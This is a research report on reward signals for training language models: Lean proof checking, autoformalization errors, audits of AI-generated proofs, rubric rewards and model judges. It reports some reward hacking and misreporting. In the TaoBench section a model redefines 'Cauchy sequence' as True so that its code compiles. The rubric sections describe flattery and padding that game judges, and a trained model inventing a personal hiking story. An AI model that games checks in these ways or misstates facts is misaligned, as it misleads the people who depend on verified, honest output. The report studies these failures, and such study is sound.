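AlphaProof uses Lean as its learning environment. At each step, it receives the current state of a proof, consisting of the known facts and the remaining goals, and proposes a tactic. Lean then runs the tactic and returns the new state, or reports an error. An attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or when the allotted computation runs out.

Every tactic subtracts one point from the score, so AlphaProof learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal into independent parts, only the longest part counts. If one part takes three tactics and the other takes seven, the score from the split onward is −7, not −10. Hubert and colleagues note that this encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty. Before this stage, AlphaProof had learned to imitate human experts from about 300,000 examples of single steps in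 Mathlib proofs. But the reward doesn't require a stored proof or a judgment of how good an argument is.

Learning from this reward requires many problems, and people had written far too few in Lean. The researchers therefore used a version of Google's Gemini to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language, a process called autoformalization. It turned about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal ones. Some were mistranslated, but this hardly mattered for training, because AlphaProof randomly tried either to prove or to disprove each statement, and a mistranslated problem is still a definite claim it can practise on.

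A bad translation matters a great deal when someone wants the answer to a particular question. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some of these asked contestants to find an answer before proving it, so a Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days, during which the system trained further on variants of the problem. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, and the combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

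A year later, systems that wrote ordinary prose reached gold within the contestants' time limit. This suggests that formal checking slowed AlphaProof down, although the prose systems also used newer models. AlphaProof also depended on the Mathlib library, which did not adequately cover Olympiad geometry, so DeepMind needed the second system.

### JURY-RL: votes propose, Lean decides

AlphaProof works inside Lean from start to finish. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use Lean to train models that answer in ordinary language. For each problem, the generator writes eight solutions, and its most common final answer $\hat a$ becomes the candidate. A separate pipeline translates the claim "the answer to this problem is $\hat a$" into Lean and searches for a proof. The reward for solution $i$, with final answer $a_i$, is

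$$r_i = \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a] + (1-\delta)\, r_i^{\text{ResZero}},$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if Lean verifies the candidate and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, every solution that gave the verified answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. Checking only the winner of the vote saves a great deal of computation, since proof search is expensive.

The vote alone would be a poor reward because a model can agree with itself on a wrong answer. The harder question is what to do when Lean verifies nothing, since the answer may be wrong or the pipeline may simply have failed to translate or prove it. For these cases, Chen and colleagues designed a fallback reward called ResZero. Let $\alpha$ be the share of solutions that gave the most common answer. Solutions with that answer receive $-c\alpha + c\alpha^2$, where $c$ is 0.01. Every other solution receives

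$$\alpha\,(z_i - \bar u) + c\alpha^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the fraction of the other minority solutions that agree with it and $\bar u$ is the average of these fractions.

Suppose five of the eight solutions give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20, and Lean can't verify 12. Each solution with 15 receives about +0.11, the one with 20 receives −0.20, and the five with 12 receive almost zero. The rewards add up to zero, which keeps training stable. But most of the positive reward goes to 15, the second most common answer, which nobody has checked. If 12 is correct, training pushes the model slightly towards a wrong answer.

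Averaged over three generators and a range of benchmarks, ResZero still scored 1.3 points higher than giving no reward when the majority answer was unverified, and 6.1 points higher than rewarding that answer anyway. JURY-RL as a whole roughly matched training with an answer key and beat training with a model judge by 1.0 to 2.3 points, depending on the generator.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often each check was right on the training problems:

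| Check | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lean pipeline | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% |

If both checked the same answers, these figures imply that the Lean pipeline accepted about half as many wrong ones as the judge. That is an advantage, especially for training, where false acceptances do the most harm. Yet about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Chen and colleagues trace these errors to steps before the kernel, such as autoformalization, which left the kernel checking valid proofs of the wrong statements.

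### Proving the wrong statement

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A sensible translation says that for every number $n$ there is a number $p$ that is greater than $n$ and prime. Suppose the model writes this instead:

```lean
theorem infinitely_many_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p :=
  fun n ↦ ⟨n, fun h ↦ absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)⟩
```

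The arrow means "if … then", but the statement needed "and". As written, it means that for every $n$ there is some $p$ such that, if $p$ is greater than $n$, then $p$ is prime. The proof picks $p = n$. Since no number is greater than itself, the "if" part is false and the claim holds automatically. The same trick would prove that there are infinitely many even primes. The kernel correctly accepts the theorem, which has the right name and contains no `sorry`.

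Such mistakes also occur in practice. For *TAOBENCH*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared 150 exercises from Terence Tao's analysis textbook to test provers. They found that a language model asked to make the code compile could quietly change its meaning. In one example, it defined "is a Cauchy sequence", a basic notion of convergence, as "True", which made it trivial to prove that any sequence is Cauchy.

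The researchers also had GPT-5.1 translate the exercises from the textbook's own definitions to Mathlib's. They kept a translation only if it compiled and GPT-5.1 judged it equivalent to the original. Human experts then found 33 problems, many of them subtle, in the 150 translations that passed both tests. GPT-5.1 is old by now, and newer models probably do better. But the study shows that compiling is weak evidence that a translation preserves the original meaning, and that a model judge can miss errors even in statements a few lines long.

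Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that faithful autoformalization is, in a precise sense, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no program can solve. Such a result rules out a translator that is always right, but not one that is nearly always right. They also examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and they argue that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. Such a mismatch matters to anyone who relies on the written argument. It doesn't by itself undermine the theorem, because a Lean proof by a different route still establishes the theorem if the Lean statement expresses it correctly.

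### OpenAI's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but did not disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), an internal model produced the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results. The Lean files contained no `sorry` in the main results.

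Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, use this release to separate three questions that "the proof has been verified" tends to blur:

- whether the derivation is valid, which the kernel checks
- whether the formal statement means what the original question meant
- whether the result is new and important

They measured how much reading the second question requires. The proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statement files 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. OpenAI had put the statements in separate files so that people could inspect them without reading the proofs.

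The reading was short but difficult. The twelve statement files introduced 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorems, even though every file imported Mathlib. The file for a lattice problem that matters to cryptography defined its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, a standard class of computational problems. A reader who knows the standard concepts must still compare each of these definitions with the usual one. OpenAI's records listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", so no human expert appears to have signed off on the statements.

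Kallel and El Louadi argue that software cannot take over the work of checking that a formal statement matches an informal question. A program can compare the two only after the question has been formalized, and then someone has to check that formalization too. The process ends only when a person judges that the formal and informal versions mean the same thing.

That rules out a formal proof that the translation is faithful. A language model can judge this too, by reading the informal question and the Lean statement side by side as a human expert would, but it can be wrong, as the TaoBench translations showed. Checking proofs in Lean therefore still requires a fallible judge, but the judge reads a few hundred lines instead of a few hundred thousand.

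One of the ten results shows how hard it can be to settle such matters. OpenAI's model produced a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, the idea that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it. Parts of the critique also looked machine-written. Some participants resorted to asking language models who was right, and the dispute was still open four weeks later.

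Kallel and El Louadi consider this the kind of mismatch that takes the most work to audit, because a reader can't resolve it from the statement alone. But they also say that the Lean statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy the condition, even if a critic doubts the supporting lemmas. Only a flaw in the kernel could invalidate that check, and OpenAI had enabled a second, independent kernel. This was a sensible precaution, since OpenAI's files specified Lean 4.32.0, the release just before the July fixes.

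Other definitions in the same file leave more room for doubt. One defines a property of groups by considering only spaces up to a certain size. This is probably harmless, because any larger counterexample would contain a smaller one. But a reader needs to know both the subject and Lean to notice the restriction and see why it probably doesn't matter.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's May 2026 counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. It came without a Lean certificate of this kind, but on the same day five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. Two cases from one company don't establish a general pattern, but they illustrate a drawback of formal checking that is easy to overlook. A mathematician who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, so tends to notice if the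 theorem is badly stated. If nobody reads the proof, someone has to check separately that the theorem is stated correctly.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a far larger set of 722 manuscripts, covering 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Two days later, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that Lean had verified 162 of the manuscripts, or 22%. In November, the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) said that around 45% came with some Lean code.

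The two counts may use different criteria, since a paper can come with Lean code that proves only part of it. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem matches only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but a reader who learned only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think it did.

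The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Lean's kernel catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can easily miss, so the episode fits the case for Lean. But it is weak statistical evidence, because there was really only one error. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error would probably have turned up among them even if formal checking made no difference.

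The code also has to compile, which can be a serious obstacle for outsiders. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the Xena blogger ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled.

### Auditing the statement

Lean's supporters have several ways to narrow the gap between a theorem's formal statement and its intended meaning. The simplest is to use definitions that many people have examined. Mathlib's contributors review its definitions carefully, so a reader can take them on trust. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using them wherever they exist, which may also help provers. In Taylor and colleagues' tests on textbook exercises, the average success rate of specialised provers was about 26 percentage points lower with the textbook's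 own definitions than with Mathlib's.

Mathlib, though, does not yet have the definitions needed for much of current research. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines on top of the library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians and Lean experts responded to OpenAI's October release by warning against formalizing everything as fast as possible. They want a large, coordinated effort, but they think a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

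Authors can also make their statements easier to audit. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that put its main theorems, and every definition they need beyond Mathlib, in one file of 170 lines, while the whole project is more than a hundred times as long. A reader checks the short file, and comparator confirms that the long proof establishes the statements in it. After the July bug, it makes sense to run an independent checker as well.

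A proof can provide some evidence that its statement is right. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which says that every such group appears on a known list. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. The post argues that the best evidence for these definitions is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem. If a mistake had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But this argument doesn't rule out a mistake that made the list too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove, as happened with the primes.

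Kallel and El Louadi want journals to name the person who checks a formal statement against the original question, and to treat this check as separate from refereeing the proof. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the first, only the kernel has checked the result. At the second, the result's authors have separated the statements for others to audit. Kallel and El Louadi place OpenAI's August release at this level. At the third, a named expert has audited the statement, and at the fourth, someone has also published the argument that it matches the informal question.

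The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked in some of these ways. *ProofVMM* (2026), a framework for auditing Lean proofs, cites a verification by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. It also cites an independent audit that reran the kernel check on all 175,187 modules and examined the statement separately. Examining the statement was a far smaller task, because Mathlib already defines the zeta function and the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state.

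## The case for written criteria where there is no proof

Lean can't check most of the work people pay for, because nobody can state "this is good advice for a patient with chest pain" in a formal language. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, gives research reports as a typical example of work that people regard as non-verifiable.

Advocates of rubrics reply that experts can usually list what good work contains, even if they can't prove that the work is good. A doctor might write that a response must tell the patient to call an ambulance and must ask about current medication. A language model can then check each item, which should be easier than judging the whole response at once. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting reward as partial credit, because a response can earn some of it for the items it gets right.

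*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics as a middle ground between two established kinds of reward. Answer keys give clear verdicts but exist for few tasks. Human preferences between pairs of responses can cover any task, but models trained on them tend to pick up superficial habits, such as writing at length.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues developed their method at the data company Scale AI. It works as follows:

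1. The researchers set general principles. A rubric should reflect expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality, give more weight to what matters more, and consist of items that a judge can check one by one without outside information.
2. For each prompt, a language model reads the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 items. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid.
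3. The generator writes 16 responses to the prompt, and a judge (GPT-4o-mini) scores them against the rubric. These scores are the rewards for training.

In the simplest version, the judge decides separately whether each item is satisfied. The reward for a response $\hat y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. With a single item, "matches the stored answer", the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR.

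One question in the medical training data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full requirement is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dose), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky.

Suppose response A calculates the 780 mEq, explains that doctors should start with only part of it, and then recommends 400. Response B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation. On four of the rubric's seven items, they would score as follows:

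| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **0.67** | **0.57** |

Response A wins even though the question was about the dose and it gets the dose wrong. The instructions for writing medical rubrics say that a response missing an essential item is invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce this rule.

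In the version that did best in the experiments, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one overall rating from 1 to 10, without using the formula. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with a judge that gave the same kind of rating without a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained without them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, it scored up to 7% higher.

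GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the larger gain may come from fitting that model's grading biases. The smaller gain on the multiple-choice test is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key.

### The reference answer behind the rubric

The judge in the bicarbonate example never sees the reference answer, but one of the rubric items contains the reference dose. The method uses the reference answer to write the rubric instead of showing it to the judge during scoring, so someone still has to answer the question first.

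Gunjal and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained the same model with several kinds of reward and evaluated it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

| Basis for the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric, no reference | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

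They conclude that expert guidance is crucial, and writing the rubric with a reference did add 3.9 points. But a rubric written without one had already added 8.1 points, about two-thirds of the total gain, over a judge with neither rubric nor reference. The 8.1-point gain is more encouraging for universal verifiers, because a question nobody has answered has no reference to base a rubric on. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without references, the score rose to 34.2%. Better rubric writers may therefore close much of the remaining gap, although all these figures come from one small generator and one benchmark.

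Other sources can replace a reference answer. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* draws its rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and gives supporting material to the judge but not the generator.

### Combining the scores

The evidence that careful weighting helps is weak, even though changing the weights is the obvious way to stop response A from winning. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on AI agent safety, found that weights the judge chose for each task performed about as well as one fixed set.

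Adding up the scores for separate criteria may be a bigger problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on weighted sums for medical consultations covered more of its rubrics, but its responses were less appropriate than the untrained model's. It could make up for missing the most important decision by adding unrequested advice. Grouping the criteria so that they had to be satisfied together, with their wording unchanged, recovered a third of the loss.

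Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe several other alternatives to a plain sum. Their system, Rubicon, uses more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. One of its rules is a veto, under which failing a critical item cancels the credit for everything else. *CARE* (2026) writes the same idea as a formula:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \cdot \prod_{i \in V} s_i,$$

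where $r$ is the ordinary rubric reward, $V$ is the set of veto items, and $s_i$ is 1 if the response satisfies item $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the correct dose were a veto item, response A would get 0 and response B would keep its 0.57.

Rubicon uses a veto to give zero to any response that opens by praising the user's question or describes itself as thorough or well organised, whatever its other merits. Either habit can raise a judge's score without improving the response.

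Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails a good response on a veto item 5% of the time, and there are four such items with independent errors, about 19% of good responses get no reward. Vetoes are therefore safest for items that are easy to check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to items that a program can check, and Rubicon's "hard" rubrics are short programs that, for example, confirm that an essay contains a required word.

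Rubicon's saturation rule discourages responses that excel on one dimension and neglect the others. Once a dimension's score passes a threshold, further improvement adds less and less to the reward. A simple version would cap each score at 4 out of 5. A response that scores 5 for empathy and 3 for accuracy would then total 7, while one that scores 4 for both would total 8. Without the cap, both would total 8, so the generator could make up for errors by adding sympathy instead of correcting them.

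A sum can also spend effort on items that don't distinguish between responses. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so an item that all of them satisfy raises every score equally and has no effect. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a solution from the design of exams. In the standard two-parameter model, a response of quality $\theta$ satisfies item $j$ with probability

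$$P(c_j = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}},$$

where $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones. A network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the item. The reward then depends on what the whole pattern of passes and failures implies about $\theta$, and items with a high $a_j$ count for more. This assumes that all the items measure a single underlying quality, which is questionable for a rubric that covers both medical accuracy and tone.

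### What Rubicon achieved

For qualities such as creativity and empathy, Rubicon comes closer than Rubrics as Rewards to the ideal of having experts set the standard. Experts chose the dimensions to judge before the team looked for examples and generated matching tasks. One rubric made this way scores a response's emotional connection with the user, its insight and its composition.

Huang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples. Its average score over seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, averaged 68.1. More than a third of the improvement came from a 13-point gain on one benchmark, Judgemark, and the average gain on the other six was 3.9 points.

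Training on some rubrics also made the model worse at meeting others. Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered two scores for following strict instructions by about six points each. Huang and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect" and reduced it by training in stages, with strict instructions first and open-ended tasks later. Developers who want one judge to cover many fields will probably run into the same conflict, even if the judge applies every rubric correctly.

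### Language models as reward models

The overall rating in Rubrics as Rewards already gives the judge some freedom in how it applies the list of criteria. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method without a list, RLLM, in which a language model reasons in writing about a response and then scores it. The paper considers rubrics a special case of this method, since a capable judge can apply suitable criteria that nobody has written down.

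They compare RLLM with RLVR and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the classic form of RLHF, people choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to give the chosen response $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected one $y_r$. It does so by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of two points, for example, corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the first response. This kind of reward model outputs a number without any reasoning, which limits its use on difficult problems.

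Aggarwal and colleagues also built PrincipiaBench, a set of 2,558 problems in mathematics, physics and engineering. The answers are objects such as equations, sets and matrices, which matching programs often fail to recognise. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on similar problems, using different verifiers to compare its answers with the references. The results suggest that a verifier can seem fairly accurate in a test and still be harmful in training. A small verifier matched human labels on 83% of a set of disputed answers, but training on its verdicts lowered the model's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. A stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the labels on 95%, and training on its verdicts raised the score to 31.8.

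For RLLM, the researchers first trained the judge. A 1.7-billion-parameter generator wrote 16 answers to each problem, GPT-OSS-120B labelled them right or wrong, and a 32-billion-parameter judge earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. The judge then supplied the rewards while the generator practised on 3,000 problems whose answers a matching program couldn't check. The table shows the generator's average accuracy on five mathematics contests and its accuracy on PrincipiaBench's physics problems:

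| Source of the reward | Uses reference answers | Contests | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| RLHF, reward model with the best contest result | No | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| RLVR, matching program | Yes | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| RLLM, prompted 120B judge | No | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| RLLM, prompted 32B judge | No | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| RLLM, trained 32B judge | No | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| RLLM, trained 32B judge | Yes | 43.2 | 19.4 |

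The comparison with RLVR is a little unfair, because the problems were chosen so that the matching program would fail on them. But even when trained on problems the program could check, RLVR reached only 39.6 on the contests. The judge without reference answers also did as well on the contests as the one with them.

The trained judge beat GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that had labelled its training data. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to on-policy training, in which the judge learns from answers by the same generator it will later score. Judges trained on other models' answers led to contest averages of 41.1 and 40.4, below the 41.9 of the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge, probably because each generator makes its own kinds of mistakes.

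The benefit of training the judge is less certain. The trained judge's average lead over the untrained judge of the same size is 1.5 points, but most of that comes from one contest, HMMT 2024, where the generator scored 33.3 with the trained judge and 26.7 with the untrained one. On the other four contests, the lead averages only 0.3 points. The lead over the larger judge is more certain, averaging 2.7 points on those four.

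The evidence is weaker for tasks with no definite answer. For these, the researchers used an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model to compare pairs of its own responses to 1,000 user prompts. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the resulting model won 43.9% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 43.0% for the best RLHF model. It did better than RLHF on a set of hard prompts, but worse than one RLHF model on creative writing (14.7% against 15.8%). When the models answered without reasoning first, RLLM did better than RLHF on all three tests. Language models judged all these comparisons. Aggarwal and colleagues left on-policy training of the judge for such tasks to future work, so their most striking result applies only to problems with right answers.

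### Kimi K2's critic

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI's K2 model judges its own responses using written criteria. The model ranks the responses by comparing them in pairs. It applies core rubrics on matters such as clarity and relevance, rules against gaming the evaluation, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of tasks. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but the model may weigh the others against its own judgment of quality.

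A model that grades itself could reinforce its existing preferences. Moonshot guards against this by continually updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgement there will carry over to subjective tasks. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on users' votes, but this is weak evidence that the critic works, because many other factors contributed to the model's performance.

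The technical report warns that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics penalise disclaimers and hedging and favour direct answers.

### Rewarding what is easy to list

K2's overconfidence illustrates the main objection to written criteria, that a rubric rewards what is easy to list. "Contains no disclaimers" is easy to write and check. "Is exactly as confident as the evidence allows" is a better rule, but a judge needs the evidence to apply it.

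One of Rubicon's showcase examples has a similar problem. Its rubric called for a plain, restrained narrative that feels authentic. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it has no such experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with the line "My body was a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present this as successful style control, but the story is neither plain nor true, and the rubric had no item for truthfulness.

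One reply is to write longer and more specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that full rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for essential items alone, and that rubrics written for each prompt beat a generic one. Longer rubrics don't have to make responses longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model's rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its responses became a third shorter.

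But removing the pitfall items made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models have trouble writing good ones because anticipating the most common or serious mistakes often takes human expertise. If so, the mistakes that rubrics miss will tend to be unexpected ones.

Huang and colleagues revise the rubrics as problems appear. They looked through early training runs for responses with suspiciously high rewards, and used what they found to write the veto on flattery and self-praise. This allowed longer and more stable training, though it depends on someone noticing the problem. They also found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

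The most promising reply is to let the judge consider things that aren't on the list, as RLLM and K2's critic do. The success of the overall rating in Rubrics as Rewards gives this some support. But it makes the score harder to audit. With a weighted sum, a doctor can see that response A lost a third of its reward because of the dose, whereas an overall rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't show where the points were lost, so the doctor has to trust the judge.

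## How often model judges accept wrong proofs

Proofs are a good test of model judges because experts can usually settle whether a proof is valid. Judges accept from about 2% to about 80% of wrong proofs, depending on the model and the test. The rate varies greatly with how the researchers chose the proofs and whether they gave the judge a reference solution or a marking scheme.

### AdvancedMathBench

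*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested eleven models as judges of 888 proofs, mostly at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral exams. Language models wrote the proofs, and experts with PhD-level training labelled them. The judges saw only the problem and the proof.

The experts distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix. One problem was to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. A model's proof showed that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this gap as fatal and an earlier mix-up of two sign conventions as recoverable.

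The table gives the results in percent for nine of the judges. The last column is a stricter score that also depends on the judge's reasons.

| Judge | Right proofs accepted (true positive rate) | Wrong proofs rejected (true negative rate) | Score on wrong proofs, counting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
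| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the correct proofs but also 62% of the wrong ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) accepted only 27% of the wrong proofs but rejected 21% of the correct ones.

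These error rates are probably higher than they would be on a random sample of proofs. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each proof several times, kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied, and dropped those that were trivial to judge. The labels are also strict, since a proof counts as correct only if it has no errors of either kind. A judge that overlooks a confused sign convention may therefore be counted as accepting a wrong proof. But this strictness probably doesn't explain most of the false acceptances. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, 74 had errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps or false claims, and 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument.

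### How many accepted proofs are right

People who use a judge to filter proofs mostly care about how many of the accepted ones are right. As in the first section's example of 1,000 attempted proofs, this depends partly on the base rate, the share of right proofs among all those submitted. If the base rate is $p$, the share of accepted proofs that are right is

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})},$$

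where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates.

Suppose a generator submits 1,000 proofs and 200 of them are right. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5-xhigh would accept 158 of the right proofs and 214 of the wrong ones, so about 42% of the accepted proofs would be right. If 500 of the 1,000 were right, it would accept about 395 right proofs and 134 wrong ones, and the share would rise to 75%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the shares in these two cases would be 28% and 61%.

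So a developer who used either judge to train a generator on problems it rarely solves would reward more wrong proofs than right ones.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues use a form of meta-verification in testing, as DeepSeek did in training. They have GPT-OSS-120B compare each judge's analysis with the experts' notes. A judge that rejects a wrong proof gets:

- 1 point if it finds the fatal error and all the relevant minor ones, without significant false complaints
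- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses minor ones or adds a few minor false complaints
- 0.5 if it misses the fatal error

A judge earns nothing for accepting a wrong proof. The rules are still generous, since it gets half a point for rejecting one without finding what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5-xhigh's score on wrong proofs drops from 73.3 to 55.1 under these rules, so its correct rejections earned an average of about 0.75 points. Scores on right proofs hardly change, because a judge that accepts a right proof has no errors to identify.

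GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time when it had the experts' notes to compare with. When it judged proofs without notes, it accepted 61% of the wrong ones. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the gap is a good reason not to treat results from judges with a reference as evidence about judges without one.

### Strong provers as judges

Kong and colleagues compared models' ability to write proofs with their ability to judge them, using 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs to be judged. A model's score as a prover correlated strongly (0.78) with its score on wrong proofs, but only weakly (0.21) with a balanced score that also counts right proofs. Judging may therefore not improve automatically as models get better at mathematics, though these correlations are rough because they come from only eleven models.

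GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best prover, with a score of 62.1, but its balanced score as a judge was 58.0. GLM-5.2 scored 36.0 as a prover but had the best balanced score as a judge, 68.1. GPT-5.5-xhigh's excessive strictness accounts for much of the gap in judging scores. It rejected 95 correct proofs across the full set of 888, and in 94 of those cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, as a real error.

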